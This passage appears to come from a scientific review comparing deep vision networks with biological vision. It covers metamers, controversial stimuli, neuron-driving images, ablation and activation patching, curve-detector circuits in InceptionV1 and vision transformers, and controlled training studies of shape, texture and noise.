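Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers too, and those they did recognise were mostly ones that people also recognised. Each network therefore seems to ignore some things that its task does not require it to ignore. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), images that matched a photograph in the late layers of several networks at once could look natural and recognisable, which supports this explanation.

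Each person may also ignore things that nobody else ignores, but nobody can compute a person's metamers to check. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design greatly reduced the problem in networks, so a recognition system need not have it. That is a good reason to try to improve the networks, but only indirect evidence about people.

The search method also affects which metamers researchers find. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different method to look for images that differ greatly from a photograph but leave a network's response much the same. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far better than they recognised metamers. A single unrecognisable metamer shows that a network ignores something people need to recognise an image. But the search method may affect how often metamers are unrecognisable, and therefore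 which network ranks worse.

### Images on which two models disagree

A controversial stimulus is an image that two models confidently classify in different ways. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used such images to compare models of human recognition. Suppose the goal is an image that model A sees as a 7 and model B as a 3. If A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7, and so on, the program maximises

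controversiality = min{A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7)}

The score is the minimum of the four numbers, so it is high only if all four are high. If A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.90 to a 3 and 0.20 to a 7, the score is 0.80. If both models give a 7 a probability near 1, the score is close to 0. The researchers used images that scored at least 0.75.

The study compared nine models that classify handwritten digits and seven that classify small colour photographs into ten categories. In the first experiment, 30 people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. In the second, two groups of 30 people each rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs. For every image, people rated the probability that each of the ten digits or categories was present. A model's score was the average correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings.

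Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to assign labels. Generative models also learn what the images look like, and can choose the category that best accounts for a new image. The table ranks the models by how well they predicted people's ratings of all the images, controversial and ordinary.

| Model | Digits (9 models) | Photographs (7 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis by Synthesis, with a generative network for each digit | 1st | Not tested |
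| JEM-20, part classifier and part generative model | Not tested | 1st |
| Gaussian KDE, which compares pixels with training images | 2nd | 7th |
| Capsule Network, scored by how well it reconstructs the image | 3rd | Not tested |
| Two adversarially trained classifiers | 4th, and in the last five | 2nd and 3rd |
| VGG classifiers | Both in the last five | 4th |
| Wide-ResNet, a standard classifier | Not tested | 5th or 6th |
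| Predictive coding network, a recurrent classifier | In the last five | 5th or 6th |
| Capsule Network, usual output | In the last five | Not tested |

No model reached the noise ceiling. When an image was computed to make two ordinary classifiers disagree, people usually couldn't recognize a digit in it, although one model confidently classified it as, say, a 7 and the other as a 3. Such images are evidence against both models. When an image was computed to make a discriminative digit model and a generative one disagree, it was almost always a readable digit, and the generative model classified it correctly.

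Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may also involve a generative process. JEM-20 had the same architecture as Wide-ResNet, but it also adjusted its input in 20 steps before classifying it, so its training may not explain all of its lead. On the controversial photographs alone, JEM-20 was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks.

The instructions may have made the models look more human-like than they are. In a pilot, some people rated every category at zero for any image that did not look natural. For the main experiment with photographs, the researchers told people that every image contained hints of at least one category and offered a bonus for finding them. Without this encouragement, people's ratings would probably have differed more from those of classifiers that label noise as a cat with high confidence.

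### Why tied models separate

Two accurate models rarely disagree on ordinary images, as with the shape and texture models tested on a thousand animal photographs. If each gets 99% of the images right, they can disagree on at most 2%. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. This works because owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. Such a network could even be more accurate than one that uses the animals' appearance.

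The two models give different answers for every controversial image, so any clear answer from a person is evidence against at least one of them.

The method also works for the similarity patterns that RSA compares. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) examined 16 layers in each of six face models. For randomly chosen faces, layers of different models predicted similar lists of dissimilarities. When the researchers optimised the set of faces to make the models' predictions differ, every layer's prediction was clearly distinct from those of the other models. Some ties in RSA may therefore come from the choice of pictures rather than a deep resemblance between the models.

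### Images that drive chosen neurons

Researchers can test a model of the brain in a similar way, by computing an image that should produce an unusual response in a real neuron. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network to design images for chosen recording sites in monkey V4. The images pushed activity at these sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They also gave the researchers partly independent control of several sites, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the image.

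Those images were synthetic. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, instead made small changes to ordinary photographs and recorded from IT. On the first day, they measured how about ten sites responded to natural images. Overnight they fitted a network to these responses by regression and used it to alter new photographs, which they showed to the monkey the next day. Let d be the list of changes in the sites' activity and u the intended direction of change, scaled to length 1. Then

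intended effect = d · u

side effect = d − (d · u)u

If only the first site is the target, the intended effect is the change at that site, and the side effect is any change at the other sites. The program searched for pixel changes that would make the intended effect large while keeping the side effect within a small limit.

The alterations were nearly invisible to people. At one site, the unaltered photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, while the altered ones averaged 514. At a second site, the unaltered photographs produced between 78 and 223, and the altered ones averaged 252. At a third, the altered photographs averaged 152, which was within the unaltered range of 27 to 164 but a large increase for most of the photographs. In four other experiments with more complicated targets, the typical intended effect was 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the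 unintended effect. The network predicted fairly well which targets would be easiest to reach, but overestimated how far the activity would move.

A regression fitted to natural images may rely on a property that is only correlated with what the neuron responds to. If the program then exaggerates that property, the neuron should not respond as predicted. The large effects are therefore better evidence for the network's predictions than an equally good score on new photographs would be, but they do not establish that the network and the neurons share a mechanism. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* reports that the layers that best matched V4 neurons often differed between natural and synthetic images, so no single layer was a reliable counterpart of V4.

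The approach has also worked in people, where *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used brain scans to show that synthesised images activated the intended regions consistently across participants. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* tested what single neurons ignore, as metamers do for networks. The researchers computed varied images that should all excite a neuron strongly. Control images that were closer, pixel by pixel, to the neuron's best image produced only 55% as much activity. The neuron therefore does tolerate the differences the model identified.

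### Severe tests without a theory of vision

In their commentary on the article by Bowers and colleagues, Golan and colleagues count metamers, adversarial images and images that drive neurons as severe tests. In each test, the hypothesis is the model itself rather than a psychological hypothesis such as "people recognise objects by shape". The search picks images for which the model's prediction is likely to be wrong if the model is faulty, so a faulty model is much less likely to pass by luck than it would be on photographs from its usual source.

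Each test is severe only for a particular claim. The metamer test checks whether a network ignores anything that people need for recognition. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass because it discards nothing, even though it could not recognise a cat.

Adversarial images test the reverse. People do not notice the changes in them, so a network that changes its answer must be using something that people ignore. The two versions of AlexNet resist adversarial images equally well but have different metamers, which shows that a network can improve on one test without improving as much on the other.

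Gaziv and colleagues found that nearly invisible changes to images had large effects on neurons in IT, as they do on networks, which complicates the usual contrast between fragile networks and stable brains. But the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the images, so the experiment does not show whether the changes would have altered what the monkeys recognised.

These tests are less helpful for finding out what is wrong. An unrecognisable metamer shows that the network has lost information by a certain layer, but not whether that information was about the outline, the arrangement of parts or a property that has no name. To find out, a researcher still needs a hypothesis and images that vary one property.

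### Images unlike anything in the world

One objection is that neither people nor networks normally encounter such images. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that many possible networks fit the training photographs equally well, so it is not surprising that these networks behave differently on other images. Someone who wants a model only for ordinary photographs might reasonably not care about those differences.

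Golan and colleagues reply that behaviour on unfamiliar images reveals the assumptions a model uses to generalise, and that a model of human vision should share people's. They also tested whether unfamiliarity alone explained the failures. One digit classifier trained on letters, scrambled images and patches of photographs, all labelled as containing no digit, still found digits in images that people could not read. When the researchers started the search from real digits instead of noise, Analysis by Synthesis again agreed best with people.

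Another response is to make the images look more natural. Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to the search. This made metamers easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more. They argue against relying on such preferences because a preference can hide what the network has discarded.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used an image generator to make controversial stimuli, images that two models classify differently, that all contained object-like forms. The four models were chosen for their resistance to adversarial images, and on average they gave their intended category a probability of 0.99 against the alternative. Sixty people mostly agreed with one another about the images, but they agreed with each model no more often than chance. The chance-level agreement is partly due to the design, since two models that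 disagree cannot both be right and four equally good models would all score about the same. But the models were almost certain of answers that people rejected about half the time, and strange-looking noise cannot be the reason because the images contained object-like forms.

The objection is stronger for rankings. Among the digit models, Analysis by Synthesis came first overall but predicted people's ratings of ordinary digits less well than the discriminative models. Among the models of photographs, the VGG network came fourth overall but was best on ordinary images. Golan and colleagues conclude that natural images will always be a necessary test, and that none of their models can be right, because the right model would have come first on both ordinary and computed images.

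## Changing the inside of a trained network

Experiments with metamers, illusions and cue-conflict images change the network's input. Researchers can also keep the image the same and change the activations inside the network. Neuroscientists do similar experiments on brains, but they cannot match the precision possible in an artificial network (DeepMind, 2018), where a researcher can set a single unit to any value and run the same image again.

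### Silencing a unit

To ablate a unit, a researcher first measures the network's accuracy on a set of images. The researcher then runs the same images while holding the unit at a fixed value, and lets the later layers compute their activations as usual. The difference measures how much the network depends on the unit:

importance = accuracy of the intact network − accuracy with the unit held fixed

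The simplest fixed value to substitute for a unit's activation is zero. But if the activation is usually around 5, a zero gives the later layers an unusual input rather than a missing one. Researchers therefore often use the unit's mean or median activation over many images, which removes information about the current image but keeps the unit at its typical level.

Ablation can show that a network relies on a confound. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often include graffiti. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces a transformer's answer for one such photograph to three sparse autoencoder features, which the researchers labelled graffiti, container and wheel. They found similar misleading features in seven categories, ablated them, and compared the network's scores for pictures of the real object with its scores for pictures that contained only the misleading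 feature, such as graffiti without a freight car. On average, the original network scored the real object higher in 85.4% of pairs, and the altered network did so in 90.4%. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. The photographs that activate the graffiti feature could have suggested that the network relied on it, but the ablation was needed to establish this.

A drop in accuracy does not show what the ablated unit does. If ablating a unit makes a network worse at recognising cows, the unit may respond to cows or to grass, or it may make an adjustment for brightness that many later units depend on.

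### Selective units and important units

A unit is selective if it responds strongly to one category and weakly to the others. A common index compares its average activation for the preferred category, a₁, with its average for all the others, a₂:

selectivity = (a₁ − a₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. Selective units are the easiest to describe, so it is tempting to assume that they also do most of the work. Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption at DeepMind in 2018 by deleting units and measuring the effect on image classification. Hu and colleagues summarise the result: a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. They cite the same conclusion from a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty, which compared category selectivity in networks and in the human brain. (Ratan Murty also worked on the article by Hu and colleagues.)

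Bau and colleagues, however, found in 2020 that manipulating some units with a recognisable meaning does change what a network does. The findings are compatible, because some selective units can matter even if selectivity does not predict which ones. A unit with a selectivity of 0.8 has little effect if the next layer gives it weights near zero. A unit that responds equally to all animals has a low score for any single species, but recognising many categories may depend on it.

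Whether a unit counts as important also depends on how importance is measured. Suppose that deleting one unit lowers accuracy for zebras from 80% to 40% and does not change accuracy for ImageNet's other 999 categories. Overall accuracy then falls by only 0.04 percentage points. A researcher who looks only at the overall figure would call the unit unimportant, although deleting it makes the network miss half of the zebras it used to recognise.

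### Moving an activation from one image to another

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had for a different image. The researcher runs the network on two images that differ in one respect and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the network on one of the images again, overwrites a chosen activation with the stored value from the other image and lets the network finish. If the answer moves towards the answer for the other image, the activation carries information that the network uses at that point.

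In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used this method on a vision transformer that counts. They took a 12-layer network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 750 simple pictures, each with one to ten black squares and rectangles. Every shape filled whole patches of the transformer's grid, so they knew which patches contained an object. The network counted perfectly, including in the 250 pictures they had held back for testing.

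In the main example, one picture contains a square and a rectangle, and the other only the square. The network outputs "two" for the first and "one" for the second. The experimenters moved activations between the pictures in both directions, one layer at a time. They also trained decoders to read the total count from a single patch or from the class token, which the final classifier uses.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
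|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the rectangle's patches changes the answer | Yes | No | No |
| Replacing the square's patch changes the answer | No | Yes | No |
| Replacing the class token changes the answer | No | No | Yes |
| Decoder reads the count from an object's patch | Poorly | Better, but imprecisely | Over 90% correct |
| Decoder reads the count from the class token | Poorly | Over 90% correct | Over 90% correct |

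In the middle layers, replacing the square's patch from the one-object picture with its patch from the two-object picture made the network answer "two" for the one-object picture. The square is the same in both pictures, so by those layers its patch evidently carried information about the rest of the picture.

Decoding alone would have misidentified where the count affects the network's answer. In the middle layers, the decoders could recover the count from the class token, but replacing the token had no effect on the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers overwrote the change because they were still adding information from the patches to the token, though they call this account preliminary. In the final layers, the decoders could recover the count from the objects' patches, but these no longer affected the answer. After the last layer, the patches cannot affect the answer, because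 the classifier uses only the class token.

In the middle layers, the decoding task was harder than the patching task. The decoders had to choose among ten counts, while patching in the main example only had to move the answer between "one" and "two". A patch that signals only that other objects are present would do poorly at the first task and well at the second. Further tests fit this explanation. When Huang and Chang moved the rectangle's patches from a picture of four objects into a picture of the rectangle alone, the answer rose from one to two but never reached four. They found the same general pattern across 20 pairs of pictures, but they tested only one network and used very simple images.

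The difference between readable and used information also applies to brains. Hu and colleagues cite research in which an object's category could be decoded from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these parts predicted how people categorised it.

### Ten units that respond to curves

One of the most detailed studies of individual units concerns a family of ten in an early layer of InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes them as curve detectors, which respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different preferred orientation. The researchers chose curves partly because most people in the field accept that networks contain edge detectors, while many doubt claims about detectors for ears or faces. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units are close enough to the input to trace their connections back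 to the pixels.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) first observed how one unit responded to ImageNet photographs. The unit was active in only 11% of cases. Clear curves in its preferred orientation activated it most strongly, while curves that were too flat or slightly rotated activated it more weakly. Curves facing another way produced its most negative values, before the network replaced them with zero. However, many of the strongest examples were clocks, so the photographs alone could not rule out that the unit was a clock detector.

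Cammarata then sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without knowing how strongly the unit had responded to them. The groups were curves, imperfect curves, curves in another direction and images without a curve. The labels matched the activations well, and nearly all of the strongest activations came from curves. But strong activations are rare, and across the whole dataset curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and to curves too subtle for the labeller, who had begun to see afterimages from looking at so many. They may be right, but one person's labels leave considerable doubt about the weaker responses.

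The researchers next ran controlled experiments on images. When they rotated photographs that activated one unit, its response faded and the unit for the next orientation became active. They also drew thousands of artificial curves, varying only orientation and curvature. Some drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, though they contained no clock. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner into a curve. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

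Feature visualisation also produced curves. Cammarata and colleagues regard this as evidence of cause, because everything in the image is there to raise the unit's activation. The visualisations do show that a curve is enough to activate the unit, and the drawings support this without relying on an automatic search. But both methods show only how an image affects a unit, not how the unit affects the network's answer.

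To find out how the units work, the researchers examined the weights. InceptionV1 has simpler curve detectors in the preceding layer. Each connects to a later detector through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. If the two units respond most strongly to similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or near zero. If the simpler detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the same curve are negative. The later unit therefore adds evidence for short pieces of a curve along the right path and subtracts evidence for pieces that bend the other way. In the following layers, units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes receive input from the curve detectors.

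Reading the weights is observation, but it leads to a hypothesis precise enough to test by building the circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial version of InceptionV1's curve-detection circuit by setting the weights by hand. The hand-built units responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The proposed algorithm is therefore sufficient for this kind of curve detection. This does not by itself show that InceptionV1 uses nothing else, because two circuits can respond alike to drawings and differ on photographs. A stricter test replaces the learned units with the hand-built ones and measures how well the whole network still classifies photographs.

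The original family of ten units also covered some orientations poorly, which Cammarata and colleagues explained partly by other units that respond to curves in two orientations. Sparse autoencoders trained on InceptionV1's early layers later revealed additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the family, and separated some units with several meanings into simpler features. The earlier researchers had identified a real group of features but missed some of its members because they looked at one unit at a time.

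### Are weights already causal evidence?

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network to a compiled computer program whose instructions are the weights. On this view, a researcher can read the network's causal structure from the weights instead of inferring it from correlations. This is correct for a direct connection. If a researcher raises one of a unit's inputs by 1 and leaves the others alone, the unit's weighted sum rises by that input's weight, so the experiment adds nothing to what the weight already shows. Olah and colleagues add that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

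Determining which connections matter for real images is harder. A connection contributes its weight multiplied by the activation it receives, so a large weight contributes nothing on photographs where the earlier unit is inactive. A hundred connections with a weight of 0.02 can also contribute as much together as one with a weight of 2. Voss and colleagues usually examine the largest weights and acknowledge that they do not know how much of the explanation lies in the many small ones.

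Indirect connections are even more difficult. Researchers sometimes multiply weights across two layers to estimate the effect of an early unit on a later one. Suppose an early unit connects to unit A with a weight of +2 and to unit B with a weight of −2, and both pass their activations on to a third unit with a weight of 1. The total is 2 − 2 = 0, as if the early unit had no effect. But if a photograph activates A while B stays at zero, only the path through A contributes, and the early unit has an effect of +2. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in units that detect boundaries. These units respond to a change from fine detail to a smooth surface in either direction, so the two directions cancel out in the multiplied weights.

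Transformers add another problem. For every image, they recalculate how much each patch should attend to the others, so the strength of the connection between two patches is not one of the stored weights.

Reading weights is thus good evidence for conditional claims, such as "if this edge detector is active here, it raises that curve detector's activation by this much". A researcher has to run photographs through the network to learn how often the condition holds. To learn whether the curve detector affects the answer "clock", the researcher would have to silence it or trace every path from it to the output. Olah and colleagues' seven arguments for curve detectors do not include silencing them.

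### Finding circuits in vision transformers

Tracing every path by hand is impractical in a large network, so researchers have automated the search. In a transformer, each attention head and each of the small networks between the attention layers adds its output to a running total for every patch. Later components take this total, called the residual stream, as input. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can change what one component contributes to another without changing what it contributes to the rest.

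Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use this to find the connections a transformer needs to recognise a category, such as zebra. They took 128 photographs that the network classified correctly and paired each with a version in which a program had cut out the zebra and filled the hole with plausible background. Their method works through the connections one at a time, replacing the contribution from the original photograph with that from the edited version. If the score for "zebra" hardly changes, the method keeps the replacement. The connections that still carry information from the original photograph at the end form the circuit.

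A circuit is faithful if the network performs nearly as well when only the circuit receives the original information. In an ordinary vision transformer, the researchers found circuits that used less than 10% of the connections and classified almost every picture of the target category correctly. The best competing method needed roughly ten times as many connections for similar accuracy, and randomly selected connections did far worse.

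This is strong evidence that the circuit is enough to produce the answer, but the test was lenient in two ways. All the pictures showed the target category, so a circuit that always answered "zebra" would also have scored 100%. The researchers partly addressed this by combining circuits for two categories, and the combined circuit could tell the two apart. The test also left the background in place, a design Żukowska and colleagues chose so that the circuits would concern the object. If a network recognises cows partly by grass, connections that carry information about the grass can be left out of the circuit and still supply that information, because the grass is in both versions of the photograph. The circuit can therefore be faithful without showing that the network also relies on the background.

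*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of heads and layers. If m is the score for the correct category compared with the average score for all categories, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full network − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every feature is held at its median value. If the full network scores 12, the empty network scores 2 and the circuit scores 11.4, faithfulness is (11.4 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 94%. The researchers calculated this for 1,500 ImageNet photographs and averaged over circuits of different sizes.

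| Network | Faithfulness, circuit of features | Faithfulness, circuit of single units | Faithfulness, random features | Loss when the circuit of features is removed | Loss when random features are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.1% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 99.6% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 42.8% | 27.5% | 99.8% | 90.1% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 32.4% | 27.0% | 99.7% | 84.4% |

The chosen features differ clearly from random ones in faithfulness. The losses after removal are weaker evidence, since removing random features also destroyed most of the network's performance. The researchers therefore checked the connections within each circuit by ablating the features in one layer and measuring how much the circuit's later features weakened. These later features weakened by about 54% in all three networks, compared with 31% to 36% in random circuits. The proposed connections are better than chance,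 but much of the weakening comes from disturbing the network at all.

Circuits are also useful if researchers can use them to correct a fault without causing new ones. CLIP often names a word printed on a picture instead of the object shown. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for this error and removed, along the circuits' connections, the direction in the activations that distinguishes pictures with the word from pictures without it. For a single large word, this reduced the share of pictures for which CLIP named the word from 39.1% to 2.8%, while its accuracy on pictures without text fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. The correction for text along the edges of the picture lowered accuracy more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

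The main evidence is that changes to connections outside the circuit did not reduce the error until they had badly damaged the network's accuracy. The size of the reduction, about 90%, is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the strength of the change to produce it. In a second test, the network had to match images with captions, some of which contained added words for weapons. Changing the weapon circuits cut the rate of false matches from 11.7% to about 5%, but changing random connections also cut it to about 9%. Without this control, the researchers would have credited the circuits with the whole reduction, although about two-fifths of it could come from any change of that size.

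### When an intervention misleads

Suppose two units both detect horns, and a network outputs "cow" if at least one of them is active. Silencing one unit doesn't change the output, because the other is still active, so testing them one at a time can make both seem unimportant. Copying either unit's activation from a picture of a cow into the network's processing of a picture without horns makes it output "cow", which suggests that each unit is enough. To show that the output depends on at least one of them being active, an experimenter has to silence both.

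Redundancy may also explain why the search by Żukowska and colleagues does not always find the same circuit. Circuits found for the same category with different sets of photographs had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 connections each would therefore share between 75 and 89. If two connections do the same job, the search removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. The researchers consider this redundancy real. But some of the variation probably comes from using too few photographs, because the circuits became more consistent when the search used more.

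A network can also compensate for damage. Hu and colleagues describe language models in which later components partly made up for attention heads that researchers had removed, though how much varied with the input. A part may therefore be important in the intact network even if removing it has little effect.

An intervention can exaggerate a part's role too. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a region involved in song disrupts singing immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect doesn't reflect the region's role alone.

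Something similar can happen in an artificial network when an intervention produces activations that no photograph would. If two units are always active together, silencing one creates a combination that the later layers never processed in training, so their response may reveal little about how they process ordinary images. Patching uses values from real images, which avoids extreme activations but can still create impossible combinations. In the counting experiment, for instance, the patch added activations that signalled a second object while the network was processing a picture of only one. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing pairs of images that differ as little as possible and comparing the result with equally large changes elsewhere in the network.

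Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the results of patching also depend on how researchers alter the image to create the second one, and on which output they measure. For example, replacing a zebra with plausible background tests what the network needs to detect the zebra. Replacing it with a horse would test what the network needs to tell the two animals apart, and might lead researchers to a different circuit.

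### Relevance, role and organisation

Hu and colleagues distinguish three claims that researchers can easily confuse. The first is that a part is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the network's behaviour. The second is about the part's causal role, which is the operation it performs. The third is about the organisation of a mechanism, which is how the roles of its parts depend on one another. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the next.

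Replacing the square's patch in the middle layers of the counting network changes the answer, so the patch is causally relevant there. It might hold a rough count or only a signal that other objects exist. Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a role by working out what each explanation predicts about where an effect should appear and which later activations should and should not change. Researchers could move the square's patch from pictures with two, five and nine objects into the same picture of a single square. If the patch holds a rough count, the answer should rise with the number of objects in the original picture. If it holds only a signal that other objects exist, the three patches should have about the same effect.

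The drawings and weights provide strong, detailed evidence of what the curve detectors compute, which is part of their role, but little evidence of how relevant they are to InceptionV1's final answers. If a later unit detects circles by combining curves from all sides, silencing the detector for upper curves should weaken the circle detector's response to the top of a circle and leave colour detectors in the same layer as the silenced unit unchanged. Checking this prediction would test the curve detector's role more precisely than measuring a drop in overall accuracy.

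Finding out how parts are organised usually requires changing several of them. Hu and colleagues give the example of mice, which use both halves of the brain to prepare a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the pattern it would have had without the disruption. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The two halves therefore hold partly redundant copies of the plan, and one can restore the other. Silencing only one half would have shown that its activity recovers, but not that the recovery depends on the other half.

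Researchers also have to treat their choice of parts as a hypothesis. A mechanism may be easier to describe in terms of units, features, connections or whole patterns of activity, and Hu and colleagues recommend checking which description stays the same when the network or the data change. This is difficult with the transformer circuits, because two circuits can do the same job with different sets of connections. By contrast, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a curve circuit in a vision transformer that is similar to InceptionV1's. Features for colour contrast combine into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors. The two networks have entirely different units and weights, but the steps occur in much the same order.

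## Training networks under controlled conditions

InceptionV1 and a vision transformer both build curve detectors out of line detectors, but examining the trained networks does not show why. The cause could be the photographs both learned from, the objective (the task that the loss function defines) or something that most networks have in common. To find out, researchers train new networks that differ in one factor and compare what they learn. The factor can be the images, the objective, the architecture, the amount of training or the random seed (the number that determines the starting weights).

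To explain why networks rely on grass to recognise cows, for example, researchers could train three networks on ordinary photographs and three on photographs that do not pair cows with grass. If replacing the grass with sand in new pictures lowers accuracy by 30, 34 and 38 percentage points in the first group and by 4, 6 and 8 in the second, the group averages differ by 34 − 6 = 28 points. Networks within each group differ by at most 8 points, so the pairing of cows with grass probably caused the reliance.

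### Cues that compete during training

The pixel that Malhotra, Evans and Bowers added to photographs is an extreme example of a planted cue, because it always predicted the category. Ordinary photographs contain several cues that predict the category, none of them perfectly.

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) studied which of several cues a network keeps. Hermann and Lampinen made 100,000 pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, so they could control which property predicted the label and how reliably. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to sort the pictures into seven categories. They then froze the networks and trained decoders to identify the shape, texture and colour from the upper layers.

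Decoders could identify colour, shape and texture better than chance even in networks with random weights. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they identified colour perfectly, shape less well and texture least well. Training a network to classify one property made that property easier to decode, unless decoding was already perfect, and made the others harder.

When two properties both predicted the label perfectly, the networks preferred colour to shape and shape to texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In AlexNet, the less preferred property sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training. A decoder applied only to the trained network would have shown that the network represented the property poorly, but not that training had suppressed it.

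This preference for shape over texture is the opposite of what networks trained on ImageNet showed when tested on cue-conflict images. The difference may come from the pictures, since a plain triangle is probably easier to recognise than the outline of a cat, which changes with pose. The experiment is therefore better evidence that networks favour properties they can extract easily than that they favour any particular property.

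Networks may even rely more on an easy cue than on a more reliable one. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen replaced the pictures with lists of 32 numbers, each zero or one. Half of each list contained an easy cue, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other half contained a difficult cue, which depends on how several numbers combine. The difficult cue matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy cue matched it 80% of the time, the network still relied more on the easy cue.

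The network had only 256 training examples, and a larger set might have led to a different solution. But 256 examples were enough for it to learn the difficult cue when the easy one was unreliable, so competition between the cues must be part of the explanation.

### Teaching people and networks the same categories

Training on stylised images can make a network prefer shape, but people may prefer shape for a different reason. If people prefer it only because it is the most useful cue in everyday life, they should switch to another cue when that one becomes more useful. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested this in *Feature blindness* by teaching people and networks five categories of unfamiliar figures.

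Each figure consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments. Its category depended on its overall shape and one other cue: the location of a coloured patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure. New figures then showed which cue a learner had used. The table shows how often a learner should choose the category that matches the shape, or the category that matches the other cue if the figure has no coherent shape.

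| Learner relies on | Cues agree | Cues conflict | Shape only | Other cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Often | Often | Often | At chance |
| Other cue | Often | Rarely | At chance | Often |
| Both | Often | Sometimes | Often | Often |

Twenty-five people took part in each experiment. In three experiments, shape and a second cue (patch location, segment colour or patch size) both always predicted the category, and people ignored the second cue. On figures with only that cue, they were right 20% to 24% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet learned something about shape in these experiments, but followed the second cue when the two conflicted.

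The researchers then made shape less useful, so that it predicted the category in only 80% of the training images while the other cue still predicted it in all of them. People continued to rely on shape in the same three experiments, while the network switched almost entirely to the other cue. The colour of the whole figure was the only cue that many people used instead of shape. Thirteen of the 25 relied on colour when the two cues were equally useful, and 18 of 25 when colour was more useful.

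Starting with a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet did not remove the difference. The network used shape more, but still followed the other cue when that cue was more reliable, even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last.

In a further experiment, the figures had no consistent shape. People learned to use the colour of the whole figure almost perfectly (98.7%) and the patch size moderately well (52.4%), but remained at chance for the segment colour and the patch location. They still failed after the experimenters told them which cue to look for, tripled the viewing time and offered a larger bonus. The network learned all four cues. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people may have failed because of limited working memory, since they have to compare several colours with what they remember about five categories.

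However, people who knew which cue to look for had 300 training trials, while the network went through its training images repeatedly. People might learn these cues with much more practice. They also had a lifetime of visual experience, which training on stylised photographs reproduces poorly. The frozen layers evidently still contained information about the other cues, and some other kind of training might have removed it. Still, the experiment shows that making a network prefer shape is not enough to make it learn new categories as people do.

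### Practice with noise

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, tried to remove a known difference between people and networks by changing the training. They tested 20 people and eight networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories, with two kinds of noise. In pixel noise, each pixel varies independently, as on an untuned television. In the other kind, neighbouring pixels vary together, which produces cloudy blotches.

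The researchers measured how much of the original image had to remain for an observer to get half of the answers right, on a scale from 0 (only noise) to 1 (no noise). People needed 0.255 with pixel noise and 0.315 with blotches, while the networks needed 0.535 and 0.446. The networks needed more of the image in both cases, and pixel noise was harder than blotches for them but easier for people.

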